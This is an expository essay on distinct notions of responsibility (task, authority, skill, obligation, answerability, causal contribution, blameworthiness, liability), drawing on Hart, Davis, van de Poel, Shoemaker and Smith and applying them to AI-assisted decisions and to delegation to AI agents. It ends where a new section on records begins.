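# Separating the notions of responsibility when judging the decisions of people and AI systems

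## The different things "responsible" can mean

Responsibility is a relation between an agent and something that the agent does, decides, looks after or brings about. People use the word in ordinary talk, law, engineering and moral philosophy, and it can refer to different relations. A hospital may be responsible for a patient because it admitted him for treatment, or responsible for his illness because he caught an infection on the ward. Below, a "notion of responsibility" is one of the distinct meanings of the sentence "A is responsible for X", with its own conditions and consequences.

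According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, the word "responsibility" became established in European languages only towards the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about governments that answer to the people. Twentieth-century philosophers instead connected it to free will, and asked whether people can deserve blame for actions determined by earlier causes. That debate does not address many everyday questions about responsibility, such as whose job something was.

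Those questions now also arise with artificial intelligence (AI). American judges deciding whether to release a defendant on bail can consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that the defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Suppose a judge follows a low score and the defendant commits another crime. The judge, the court, the firm behind the program and perhaps the program itself could all be called "responsible", but in different senses. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) used this setting for two survey experiments in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*. To run them, they had to list the things "responsible" might mean, and their list derives from a story about a shipwreck.

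### Hart's sea captain

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used "responsible" in several senses in a story about a ship's captain, which appears in an essay reprinted in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). The captain was responsible for the safety of his ship, passengers and crew. He spent every night of his final voyage drunk, and the ship sank, killing everyone aboard but him. He was responsible for that loss. Some people thought he was mad, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He claimed that unusually bad winter storms were responsible for the wreck. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, a civil court held him responsible for the lost lives and property, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths.

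Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility". In *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, Boxer (2014) goes through the passage and labels each use of the word with the sense Hart intended.

The captain had role responsibility before anything went wrong, because his post required him to look after the safety of the people on board. Hart used "role" broadly. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role responsibility. But he did not count every duty that comes with a role as a responsibility. A soldier whose officer orders him to pick up one piece of litter has a duty to do it, but nobody would call the litter his responsibility. Hart's best guess was that the word fits duties that are somewhat complex and need attention over a long period.

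The captain had causal responsibility for the loss of the ship, which he tried to shift to the storms. Weather, animals and faulty parts can also have causal responsibility, and it carries no criticism by itself. Johnson's encyclopedia article *Responsibility* describes a driver who runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack. Her failure to stop caused the crash, but she may not be to blame for it.

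The verdicts against the captain are cases of liability responsibility, which Hart divided into legal and moral liability. A person who is legally liable can be punished or ordered to pay, and one who is morally liable can be blamed. When the doctors pronounced the captain sane, they found that he had capacity responsibility, meaning he could understand what law and morality required, reason about it and control his conduct accordingly.

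### How later authors split the four senses

Hart listed four senses of "responsible", but the philosopher Joel Feinberg, working independently in the 1960s, listed ten or eleven (Gardner, 2008, *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*). Gardner thinks careful pruning would have reduced Feinberg's list to something like Hart's, since many of the extra senses are shades of English idiom with little philosophical interest. Which senses deserve separate entries depends partly on what the list is for. Someone evaluating a decision needs to separate two senses whenever they can give different answers about the same case, and Hart's four are too few for that purpose.

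Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, a paper on the professional responsibility of engineers, distinguishes nine senses of responsibility. He divides Hart's role responsibility into office, which is being the person in charge, and domain of tasks, which is the set of things a person is supposed to do. The distinction is useful because the two can belong to different people. When a ship's captain hands the wheel to the mate for the night, steering becomes the mate's task, but the captain is still in charge of the ship.

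Davis also divides causation into three senses. Hurricane Katrina was simply the cause of flooding in New Orleans; a careless worker is a faulty cause of an accident; and a colleague who deserves credit for a success is a good cause, a sense Davis says most discussions overlook. His other four senses are competency (being a responsible person rather than a careless or incompetent one), power (the responsibility that comes with having a skill), liability, and accountability (a duty to explain what happened). He says the list is neither exhaustive nor canonical.

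Hart did not separate blameworthiness from the rest of moral liability, but Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, does. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the framework he and his co-authors use, in which accountability, blameworthiness and liability are three separate meanings of responsibility. In the captain's case, an inquiry may call on him to account for the voyage. It may then conclude that he deserves blame, or that he does not, because a crewman had been drugging his coffee. Either way, someone may still have to compensate the families. Van de Poel also treats obligation as a separate meaning, which applies when an agent ought to see to it that some state of affairs obtains.

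### The eight notions

Lima and colleagues took six notions of responsibility from van de Poel and two, authority and skill, from Davis. They turned each notion into a sentence about someone who decides, or advises on, a bail case. The sentence for task is "It is the (agent)'s task to protect the defendant's rights"; for obligation, the agent *should ensure* that those rights are protected. These are similar in wording but different in meaning, because a person can have a task without an obligation. For example, a clerk may have the task of shredding files that a court has asked for, but no obligation to see them shredded. Conversely, a head of department may be obliged to see that patients get the right drugs without having the task of handing them out.

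In the table, A is an agent and X is a piece of work, a decision or an outcome. The three columns on the right give the nearest sense in each of the older lists.

| Notion | Definition | Test question | Hart | Davis | Van de Poel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A has the job of carrying out X itself. | Whose job was it to do this? | Role | Domain of tasks | Task |
| Authority | A is in charge of X, with the standing to decide it or delegate it. | Who could decide this, or hand it to someone else? | Role | Office | Authority |
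| Skill | A has the ability, knowledge or expertise to bring X about. | Who was able to get this right? | None | Power | None |
| Obligation | A has a duty to see to it that X obtains, whether or not A does the work. | Who ought to have made sure of this result? | Role, in part | None; nearest is domain of tasks | Obligation |
| Answerability | Others may properly demand A's reasons for X. | Who must justify this decision? | None | Accountability | Accountability |
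| Causal contribution | A's act or omission made a difference to X. | What did A's act or omission change, and by how much? | Causal | Simple causation | Cause |
| Blameworthiness, or deserving praise | A deserves moral criticism, or praise, for X. | Does A deserve blame or credit for this? | Moral liability | Faulty causation; good causation | Blameworthiness |
| Liability | A has a duty to compensate those whom X harmed. | Who must make good the harm? | Legal liability | Liability | Liability |

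The fit is rough in places. Davis's liability is wider than a duty to compensate, since it also takes in accepting blame, apologising and keeping a promise. He has no separate entry for obligation because he thinks that moral concern for other people, so far as it is a responsibility at all, just gives a person further tasks. Hart's role responsibility covers only some obligations; Boxer points out that to cover the duties every adult has, Hart would have to count being a moral agent as a role. (A moral agent is a being that can have moral duties and be blamed for breaching them.)

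Answerability has no counterpart in Hart's column. Gardner regards this as more than an oversight. He thinks Hart and Feinberg both made too much of the bad consequences that fall on wrongdoers and too little of the ability to explain oneself. Davis and van de Poel call answerability "accountability", a word that other authors use for being open to blame or sanction.

Skill is easy to confuse with Hart's capacity. A sane passenger on the captain's ship had the capacity Hart meant but could not have navigated the ship. A route-planning program may plot an excellent course without anyone supposing that it understands what morality requires. Lima and colleagues, following Davis, call skill "responsibility-as-power" and test it by asking whether the agent "has the skills needed" for the result. Capacity in Hart's sense is missing from the eight notions because it seldom answers the question of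 who is responsible for X. It is instead a precondition. Johnson, for instance, gives three conditions for being blameworthy, which are that the person had this capacity, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which adapts Hart's senses to events involving AI, also omits capacity.

### Two distinctions that cut across the list

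Some of the eight notions are descriptive and others normative. Lima and colleagues describe this as the difference between asking whether an agent *is* responsible and asking whether one *should* attribute responsibility to it. Task, authority, skill and causal contribution are descriptive, and Davis also treats his versions of them as more or less factual. An evaluator establishes them by reading a contract, checking who signed what, testing the agent's competence or reconstructing what happened. Such findings are never enough to establish obligation, answerability, blameworthiness or liability, which also require a moral or legal standard for what agents owe and deserve.

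Davis is right to include "more or less." Whether a worn bolt contributed to an accident is close to a matter of fact, but whether it was *the* cause depends on why someone asks. An engineer who wants to prevent the next accident and a relative who wants to know whom to blame will pick out different factors from the same chain of events.

The other distinction is between forward-looking notions, which are about what an agent should see to, and backward-looking ones, which are about what follows from something the agent has done. Obligation is clearly forward-looking. Van de Poel and his co-authors class accountability, blameworthiness and liability as backward-looking, and causal contribution also concerns the past. Task, authority and skill describe the situation at the time, so Lima and colleagues call them "present-looking", though their respondents grouped them with obligation.

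Davis would object to calling liability backward-looking, and he suggests that people who do so have confused it with causation. He distinguishes the two by tense. "She *was* responsible for that" usually reports a cause, while "she *is* responsible for that" usually means there is something she must now do, such as pay damages or give an explanation. Hart had noticed the same pattern, which is why he says that his captain, who is still alive, *is* morally responsible for the deaths. A duty to pay damages arises from past events and is carried out in the future, and the dispute is over which of these the label should describe. An evaluator has to examine the past events, so "backward-looking" is the more useful label, provided nobody takes it to mean that nothing remains to be done.

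The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that someone who says the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine is asserting an obligation. Most philosophers who write about "moral responsibility" instead mean that a person stands in the right relation to an action for others to hold her to account for it. The two senses are connected, because the captain's duty to keep the ship safe is a large part of why people hold him responsible for the wreck.

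### Responsible people

Hart's story also includes the remark that the captain was not a responsible person. Here "responsible" is a term of praise for a virtue, roughly that of taking one's duties seriously. Van de Poel's framework includes this virtue, but the eight notions do not. Lima and colleagues give the practical reason that notions based on virtue do not transfer easily to AI systems.

Boxer observes that the opposite of a responsible parent is an irresponsible parent, whereas the opposite of being responsible for the maps is not being responsible for them. Someone can also be morally or legally responsible for a shipwreck, but we don't praise anyone by calling them a "legally responsible person". These differences in usage suggest that the virtue belongs to a character as it shows over years, while the other notions tie an agent to a particular X. The virtue also doesn't reduce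 to capacity. Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, observes that well-behaved small children can earn the praise before they have the full capacity, while some adults with the capacity are plainly irresponsible.

Leaving out the virtue of responsibility has a drawback. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which discusses civilian harm caused by military teams of people and AI, takes over a five-part list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. That list includes virtue, as a question about how trustworthy a person or organisation is. This is sensible to ask before giving someone a dangerous system to run, but it is a poor guide to a single decision because trustworthy people also make bad decisions.

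### One accident and two answers

Doorn (2011), in *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks*, retells the collapse of a television antenna in Texas in the 1980s. One firm, Antenna Engineering, designed and built the antenna, and another, Riggers, had to hoist it up the tower in sections. The last section carried microwave baskets that got in the way of the lifting cables. Antenna Engineering would not help redesign the lift or let Riggers remove the baskets. Riggers then devised an extension to the lifting lugs without consulting an engineer. Antenna Engineering would not review the plan because it feared liability if it commented and something went wrong. The bolts on the extension failed, and the falling antenna killed five people. The bolts had half the strength they should have had, and Riggers had underestimated the stress on them by a factor of seven.

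Suppose that Anna and Ben both accept this account. Anna says that Riggers was responsible because the lift was its job, it chose the method, and its extension gave way. Ben says that Antenna Engineering was responsible because its engineers could have spotted the error and ought to have looked. They have not yet disagreed, because Anna is talking about task, authority and causal contribution, while Ben is talking about skill and obligation. A lawyer talking about liability might instead name the bolt manufacturer, which settled a lawsuit out of court.

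*A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) traces several common disputes about responsibility to mixing notions in this way. Separating the notions will not end every dispute. Anna may reply that Antenna Engineering had no obligation to review another firm's plan, especially since it had already been held liable on an earlier job, where it allowed the baskets to be removed and they were put back badly. Ben may answer that five lives outweigh a firm's legal worries. They would then have a real disagreement about what one firm owes another firm's workers, and more facts about the bolts or cables will not settle it.

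## One concept or several

Anna and Ben used "responsible" in different ways, but those uses may still relate to a single idea. People call a diet, a walk and a complexion healthy, and all three uses relate to the health of a body. If responsibility works like that, the eight notions are variations on a central one, and someone evaluating a decision could look only for that one.

Ordinary language gives limited help in deciding whether responsibility is one concept or several. Hieronymi (2019), in *Agency and Responsibility*, sorts everyday uses of the word by what could replace it. In "The extreme heat was responsible for the engine failure", for example, "caused" could replace "was responsible for". But the same words can express a backward-looking or forward-looking notion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of the question "What is a person responsible for?" Synonyms also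 can't show whether one notion depends on another.

### A test for separateness

Two notions of responsibility are distinct if each can hold without the other and each justifies a different response, meaning a difference in what other people may properly do, demand or feel. If the first can hold without the second but not the reverse, the second notion contains the first, as the notion of murder contains that of killing. The condition about responses excludes trivial distinctions. Responsibility for harm done on weekdays and for harm done at weekends can each hold without the other, but nobody has reason to respond to them differently.

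A person can contribute causally to a harm without being blameworthy for it. Davis imagines driving carefully past parked cars when a cat runs out. He brakes as fast as he can and still kills it, so he caused the death without deserving blame. Blameworthiness without causal contribution is harder to find. Davis offers a bystander who could easily save a drowning child and knowingly does nothing. He thinks she deserves blame although she caused nothing, because the child would still have died had she never been there. On the definition used here, however, her omission did make a difference, since the child would have lived had she acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a clearer case from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. The Allies sent far more bombers to Dresden than they needed to destroy it, so each pilot could plausibly say that his own bombs made no difference. Kutz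 would judge the pilots by the intentions with which they took part. If a pilot deserves blame for the destruction of the city, he deserves it without having made a difference. The two notions also call for different responses, since we try to prevent a cause from recurring but criticise a person who is blameworthy.

Blameworthiness and liability are easier to separate. The law can make an employer pay for an employee's fault, or make a guarantor pay because he signed a contract, even though neither did anything wrong. Conversely, a man who throws a brick at his neighbour's window and misses deserves blame but has no damage to pay for. An insurer can take over the employer's or guarantor's payment, but nobody can take over the man's blame.

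Someone can be answerable for a decision without being blameworthy for it. THERAC-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer that killed three patients and seriously injured three more. Davis argues that the manufacturer's engineers owed an account of what had happened as soon as the machine seemed to be involved, before anyone knew who was at fault. They would have owed it even if the investigation had cleared them. But it is hard to think of a case where someone deserves blame for a decision and yet it makes no sense to ask her why she made it. Perhaps blameworthiness is answerability with something added. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly in terms of a distinction that Gary Watson drew in 1996.

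### Watson's two faces

Watson wrote *Two Faces of Responsibility* in reply to Susan Wolf. She had attacked the view that people are responsible for whatever expresses their "real self", roughly what they most deeply value. Wolf thought this view could support only superficial criticism. In his 2020 survey of the field, *Responsibility*, David Shoemaker compares this criticism to faulting a car's bent axle for the noise the car makes. Wolf added that a traumatic childhood might have produced a person's real self.

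Watson answered that such criticism is deep enough to count as one face of responsibility, which he called attributability. An action is attributable to a person when it comes from her own values and ends. Others can then judge her virtues and vices by it, which is called "aretaic appraisal". *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* (Luvisotto, 2023) quotes Watson's example of a friend who "betrays her ideals by choosing a dull but secure occupation". We may think the friend cowardly or self-indulgent, but she owes nobody an apology, and many such choices are "nobody's business".

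The other face is accountability, which is responsibility *to* other people, who may demand certain conduct and treat a person adversely for falling short. (In Watson, Shoemaker and Smith, "accountability" means openness to sanctions or angry blame, not Davis's duty to explain.) Because adverse treatment can be unfair, Watson made it conditional on control. Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, states the condition as having had a reasonable chance, directly or indirectly, to avoid breaching the standard. A doctor who lacks the skill to treat a patient properly is still accountable if she knew what the post required and could have declined it. Watson also allowed that a squalid upbringing might soften such blame, even when a person's conduct plainly shows what he values.

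Watson's two faces of responsibility pass only half of the test. The friend with the dull job is a case of attributability without accountability, but Watson gives no case of the reverse, because he thinks people are accountable only for what is attributable to them. Shoemaker therefore finds it misleading to call Watson a pluralist. Watson wrote in 2019 that the word "faces" had misled readers, and that he had wanted to separate kinds of response, all of which belong to full-fledged responsibility. In *Responsibility and the shallow self*, Reis-Dennis (2017) argues that anger and resentment can be justified even when an action reveals nothing significant about the agent's judgments, cares or quality of will. If he is right, accountability can hold without attributability, though he acknowledges that contemporary philosophers widely agree on the opposite.

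### Shoemaker's three conceptions

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third conception of responsibility. He argued that T. M. Scanlon's theory, which ties moral responsibility to a person's judgments about reasons, conflates attributability with answerability and neglects accountability. In *Responsibility*, he gives each of the three conceptions its own object and its own mental capacity.

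| Conception | What people respond to | Capacity the agent needs | Typical responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The agent's character | Cares and commitments | Admiration, disdain |
| Answerability | The agent's judgment | Weighing reasons for and against an option | Pride, regret |
| Accountability | The agent's regard for others | Empathy | Gratitude, anger |

He writes that "none of them requires any other". That is a bold claim, since for every pair of the three conceptions he needs a case of each one without the other. His best-known cases are meant to show attributability without answerability.

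One of Shoemaker's examples is a man who fears spiders but sincerely denies that they are dangerous. Someone could ask him to justify the fear or the denial. But his irrationality consists in having both at once, and he has no view about the merits of that combination. Shoemaker argues that asking him to justify it would be pointless, yet people do hold one another responsible for being irrational.

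The other case is a serial killer's mother who judges her son to be worthless and still cannot stop caring for him. Shoemaker thinks that her love is attributable to her because it reflects who she is, but that it does not rest on reasons. If someone demanded a justification, she would have none. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, quotes the premise behind this argument, that demands for justification are "constrained by the actual capacities of their targets".

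Shoemaker wants three conceptions of responsibility partly because he is interested in people whom a single standard would exclude. Many people feel ambivalent about holding someone with a personality disorder responsible, and he explains this by saying that the person is responsible in some ways but not in others. His test case in 2011 was the psychopath. In Shoemaker (2019), *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, it is a corporation, which can produce blameworthy actions but lacks the capacities needed to be angrily blamed. He calls this a paradox and argues that only a pluralist about responsibility can dissolve it.

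### Smith's reply

Angela Smith, who devised the example of the man who fears spiders, replied to Shoemaker in a paper with the same main title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012). She holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, a person is responsible for something when it is rationally connected to their evaluative judgments, meaning their judgments about what counts in favour of what. It then makes sense to ask them to justify it. Nobody can justify their height or their heartbeat, and "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for a cause. A person can be answerable for something without being at fault, since moral criticism is appropriate only if the thing also violates a moral norm.

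In the spider example, Smith says that "he is responsible for his irrationality" could mean two things. It could mean that the man is responsible for a certain configuration of his mind, and she agrees that he cannot answer for that. But she thinks people normally mean that he is responsible for the fear and the belief, which together make him irrational. She compares him to a racist who is responsible for his contempt and for refusing to hire Black applicants. Having granted that, it would be strange to ask whether he is *also* responsible for his racism. She admits in a note that the comparison is imperfect, because contempt is objectionable by itself, while the fear and the belief need not be. She suggests that one of the two must be mistaken, even if nobody knows which. This seems a sufficient answer, because a critic who calls the man irrational is demanding that he use his judgment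 to reconsider.

Smith finds the case of the mother harder. She does not believe that the mother's love lacks reasons. A woman who gave her son up for adoption at birth would presumably not feel such love, and a woman whose son had never shown her any kindness probably wouldn't either. A shared history gives people reasons to care, and people can usually say something when asked about their deepest attachments. The reasons also don't have to be conscious. Someone with sincerely egalitarian beliefs may still treat another person's race as a reason for distrust, and Smith thinks that anyone who does so must answer for it. Shoemaker had anticipated the point about shared history and replied that such facts, if they play any part in the love, only explain it.

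The adoption example cannot settle their disagreement. A gosling's attachment also depends on its history, because it follows whatever it first saw after hatching, yet nobody supposes that it has grounds for its choice. Smith concedes, "I do not see any way of rationally adjudicating our disagreement". The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people often make up justifications for their moral attitudes afterwards, but Smith thinks this leaves the question open, since a quick, unreasoned reaction might still contain an evaluation.

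Hubbs defends Smith's position with a different argument, that a person can be answerable without having an answer. It makes no sense to ask a puppy why it destroyed a couch, because a puppy is not the kind of being that can justify anything. It does make sense to ask a person, even if he can only say "no reason". On this view, the mother's silence does not show that it was inappropriate to ask her for reasons. The disagreement is over whether a demand for reasons presupposes that the person can give reasons for the particular attitude, as Shoemaker believes, or only that the attitude is of a kind that reasons ought to govern.

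Even if some attitudes are attributable to people who cannot answer for them, Smith doubts that this would be a form of responsibility. Shoemaker had counted a feature as attributable if it is central to a person's motivation and helps to explain her conduct in moral matters. But obsessive-compulsive disorder meets both conditions, and most people would not hold anyone responsible for having it. Someone might call Joe a coward for failing to visit a friend in hospital after a gruesome accident, but would take the word back on learning that Joe has a severe form of the disorder. Smith infers that even words that describe character presuppose answerability.

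This works against Shoemaker's 2011 definition, though a narrower one might escape it. In *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, Gorman holds that an action is attributable to an agent only if the process behind it disposes the agent to approve, on reflection and at least minimally, of being moved by its motive. Gorman designed this condition with addiction and Tourette syndrome in mind. Smith acknowledges a difficulty for her own view. Someone who fears contamination seems to be judging that the world outside is dangerous, so Smith must explain why that person is not answerable for the fear. She sketches a strategy and leaves the details for elsewhere.

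Levy agrees with Smith that mere attributability is not responsibility, but he would also reject her account. He thinks a person can be bad without being blameworthy, and that blame requires control and knowledge. Phineas Gage was sober and hardworking until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, which left him dissolute and antisocial. Levy thinks Gage was then disagreeable but not blameworthy. The section on blame and praise discusses whether blame has such strict conditions.

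Finally, Smith argues that what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has breached an obligation to others. Shoemaker had contrasted two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George ignores Martha's hints every year and brings her carnations, her least favourite flowers, until she gives up and is privately disappointed in him. In the other, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. According to Shoemaker, she holds him answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith thinks George is responsible in the same way in both stories, but that his failure is more serious in the second. She changes the first story so that Martha finally bursts out that she doesn't like carnations. Smith argues that because nothing about George has changed, his responsibility cannot have changed from one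 kind to another.

Smith is right that a difference in response does not by itself make two notions, which is why the test also requires that each can hold without the other. But George has every capacity in Shoemaker's table, so we can learn little from the carnations example about an agent who can give reasons but has no empathy, which is the case where Shoemaker expects answerability and accountability to separate. Smith also grants that the response can matter. She writes that if being responsible meant being a fit target for eternal damnation, the conditions would be much stricter, and this might well count as a distinct conception of responsibility. Watson could make the same argument about milder sanctions.

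In *It's (almost) all about desert*, Rudy-Hiller traces much of the disagreement about moral responsibility to philosophers studying different things. Some take responsibility to be about whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and others take it to be about resentment, gratitude and the rest of ordinary personal relations. He thinks the field should split in two. Shoemaker denies that the disagreement is merely about words, because people excluded from the "responsibility community" also tend to lose recognition and respect.

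### Davis against putting liability at the centre

Lawyers and engineers may be tempted to unify the senses of "responsible" in a different way, by putting liability at the centre. Davis, using "liability" in his wide sense, describes how this would work. On this account, a person is liable for an event only if she caused it, was rational, had a choice, and knew or should have known what she was risking. The other senses of "responsible" require only some of these conditions. A storm is responsible for a flood in the sense that requires only causation, and someone is a responsible person in the sense that requires only rationality.

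Davis finds this satisfying but false, because he thinks none of the four conditions is strictly necessary. The bystander who lets the child drown is responsible for the death without having caused it. When Davis's four-year-old son broke a promise, Davis spoke to him as if he were morally responsible, and the boy replied with excuses or apologies, even though Davis trusted the family dog more on matters of safety. Davis had no choice about hitting the cat and could not have known it was there, but he thinks he should still stop, see whether he can help and perhaps call the police. He thinks he would be a worse person if he felt he owed nothing.

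The cat is a more persuasive example than the bystander or the broken promise. The bystander, as noted above, counts as a cause on a broader view of causation. Davis leaves open whether it is *proper* to blame a small child, so the broken promise is evidence of what parents do, not of what they should do. A critic could say of the cat that anyone nearby would have had the same duty to help, but Davis replies that duties to aid usually concern serious danger to someone, and here there may only be a mess to clean up. Even so, the sense of owing something varies. A colleague who grew up in the country told Davis that people raised there are much less likely to feel it, and Davis wonders whether he himself would stop for a rat.

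He concludes that the four conditions are reasons for or against holding someone liable, that they can outweigh one another, and that one alone may be enough in some contexts. If so, an evaluator cannot work out one notion of responsibility by subtracting from another. Finding that the driver had no choice clears him of blame for the cat's death but doesn't settle what he owes the owner.

### Responsibility as explanation

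Gunnar Björnsson and Karl Persson look for unity in the psychology of the people who judge. Björnsson and Persson, in *The Explanatory Component of Moral Responsibility*, propose that when people call someone morally responsible for an outcome, they are at root judging what explains it. More exactly, people hold someone responsible to the extent that they think three things about her "motivational structure", which covers her values, preferences and habits of feeling:

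1. Motives of this type commonly help to explain outcomes of this type. If a stalker fixes on Mr Green because Mr Green likes plaid vests, the liking explains the stalking, but only by a freak connection, so nobody holds him responsible for it.
2. Motives of this type tend to change in the right way when people hold others responsible. Carelessness does, and phobias mostly do not.
3. Her motive is a significant part of the explanation in this particular case.

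What counts as a "significant" part of an explanation can depend on what people take for granted. When a smoke alarm sounds, people say that the smoke explains it and take the battery for granted. If they had expected smoke but not a working battery, they would have named the battery. Similarly, if a bank clerk hands over money because robbers threaten to throw rotten vegetables at her car, her priorities help to explain the bank's loss. If the robbers threaten to kill her and some customers, almost anyone would hand over the money, so people take her priorities for granted and she no longer seems responsible. Someone who imagines making the decision in her place may judge differently, because they treat the threat as fixed and her choice as what varies.

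In *A Unified Empirical Account of Responsibility Judgments*, Björnsson and Persson add a requirement that the motives be morally significant, and argue that a single notion underlies people's varied intuitions about responsibility. They present this as a hypothesis about how people judge, and do not claim that it defines responsibility or justifies blame. Their notion differs from Smith's. The clerk who pays under threat of death acts on a judgment about what matters, so for Smith she is answerable for paying, though she has an excellent answer. According to the explanation hypothesis, most people would say that she is not responsible for the loss. Both can be correct, because being answerable for a payment is different from figuring in the explanation of a loss.

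### How much of the list is in dispute

These arguments do not apply to most of the eight notions. Smith claims only that moral responsibility is unified. She says that legal punishment may have its own conditions, and that these would mark a distinct conception of *legal* responsibility. Her claim is also compatible with saying that a storm is responsible for a flood, or that an employee is responsible for a task. Björnsson and Persson set aside both the purely causal sense and the sense in which Wilma is responsible for bringing the wine and Fred for the food. Whichever of these philosophers is right, the bail case still raises separate questions: whose task the decision was, who had the authority to make it, whether the program's score made a difference, and who must compensate the victim.

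Obligation also remains a separate notion, and Smith relies on it. She explains accountability as answerability for breaching an obligation to others, so the obligation must exist before anyone breaches it.

Even Smith does not equate the remaining two notions, answerability and blameworthiness. On her view, a person can be answerable for a decision that violates no norm, and so deserve no criticism for it, but she cannot deserve moral blame for something she is not answerable for. An evaluator who follows Smith can therefore drop the question of blame once it is clear that nobody could sensibly ask the agent for reasons. One who follows Shoemaker must still ask whether the decision showed a bad character or a lack of regard for others. The two evaluators will usually reach the same verdict about a competent adult. They are more likely to disagree about agents who have only some of the capacities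 in Shoemaker's table, such as a psychopath or a corporation.

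## Task and authority

Task and authority are usually the easiest of the eight notions to establish, because somebody created them by an identifiable act. For example, an employer hands a clerk files to shred, a prime minister appoints a minister, or a firm signs a contract with a roofer.

A person with a task may do whatever the work ordinarily involves, while a person with authority may decide whether the work goes ahead, how it is done, and who does it. The clerk may switch on the shredder, but if he finds a file that looks worth keeping, he can only ask whether to keep it. His manager can decide to keep it without touching the shredder. A minister has authority over thousands of tasks that other people perform.

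Authority normally comes from someone who already had it, so it can be traced back through earlier grants to something like a statute, an owner or a vote. Whether the holder may pass it on depends on the original grant. British courts normally let officials exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. They call this the *Carltona* principle, after a 1943 case about a requisitioned factory, in which the judge observed that "no minister could ever personally attend to" so many functions.

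The UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) concerns an exception. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial. The legislation let junior ministers sign such orders, but an order could be made only "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case himself. The judges thought Parliament must have deliberately separated making an order from signing it, especially when the power was so grave. They also saw no sign that deciding each case in person would have overburdened him, since a later Secretary of State did so. The junior minister therefore had the task of signing the order but not the authority to decide that Adams should be detained. The court held the order invalid and quashed Adams's two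 convictions for trying to escape, because he had never been in lawful custody.

### Cane on public office

The legal scholar Peter Cane argues that role responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power rather than on physical and mental capacities. Philosophers tend to start by asking whether an agent can understand and control what she is doing. But to tell whether a minister is responsible for prisons, we only need to know which office she holds and what the law puts in its charge. Her responsibility may also extend to far more than she could know about or do herself, which would be odd if it came from her capacities. Her best may therefore not be good enough, and she can take credit for work that others did in her name.

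Cane seems right about where the responsibility of a minister's office comes from, but capacities still matter when someone chooses a minister, and they may matter again when people decide whether to blame her. The fact that nobody needs to examine the minister's mind does not mean that a program could hold such an office. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter and colleagues say an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. People can still give an AI agent limited authority, for instance to choose any flight under a certain price, while someone else remains in charge of the trip.

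### What the delegator keeps

According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), traditional delegation always transfers responsibility for carrying out the task, along with the power to do it. Van de Poel seems to disagree. He thinks that someone who must see to it that a result is achieved cannot delegate all of that responsibility. She may be able to delegate some of the supervision, but she must then oversee how it is done.

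The two views are compatible once the notions are separated. The head of department in the earlier example must see to it that patients get the right drugs. If she gives the drug round to a nurse, the task becomes the nurse's, but she still has to check it, because handing it over doesn't ensure that patients get the right drugs. If she appoints a deputy to do the checking, she has to check on the deputy for the same reason. Her part may shrink to a monthly look at the deputy's reports, but it ends only if someone above her puts another person in charge of the department.

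Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has written this duty into its rules. Its *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* (2016) require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that anyone they delegate to is appropriate, and to oversee how that person carries out the responsibility. The duty has limits. For example, when the FCA considers whether a manager failed to deal properly with complaints of misconduct, it takes into account whether the manager had the authority to act.

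In 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose task was to watch for danger and take over, was distracted. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) use the official accident report to identify tasks that others had also performed badly. Uber did little to monitor whether its drivers were paying attention, because it underestimated how far people relax once they trust an automated system. It had also deactivated an automated braking system. Uber had given the driver the task of watching the road, but it still needed to check that she was doing so.

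Delegation to software is more one-sided, as *The Start Button Problem* notes, because the human delegator alone sets its terms. It can also involve a chain of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), considers an agent A that delegates to B, which passes part of the work to C. A may have no agreement with C and may be unable to see what C is doing. The proposal suggests that B should monitor C and send A a signed report, while A checks how well B monitors. B cannot excuse a failure by blaming C. This arrangement is van de Poel's supervision of supervision, carried out by programs.

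For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. The second option is more useful at present because an AI agent has no legal personality, so some person or company has to bear any liability it "takes on".

A delegator may remain responsible for more than supervision. *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg, 2024) describes Saba Bazargan-Forward's view that when one person deliberates and another executes, others may properly resent the first for the wrongful purpose of the second's act. This would give others grounds to blame a delegator who supervised faultlessly.

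### Records for people

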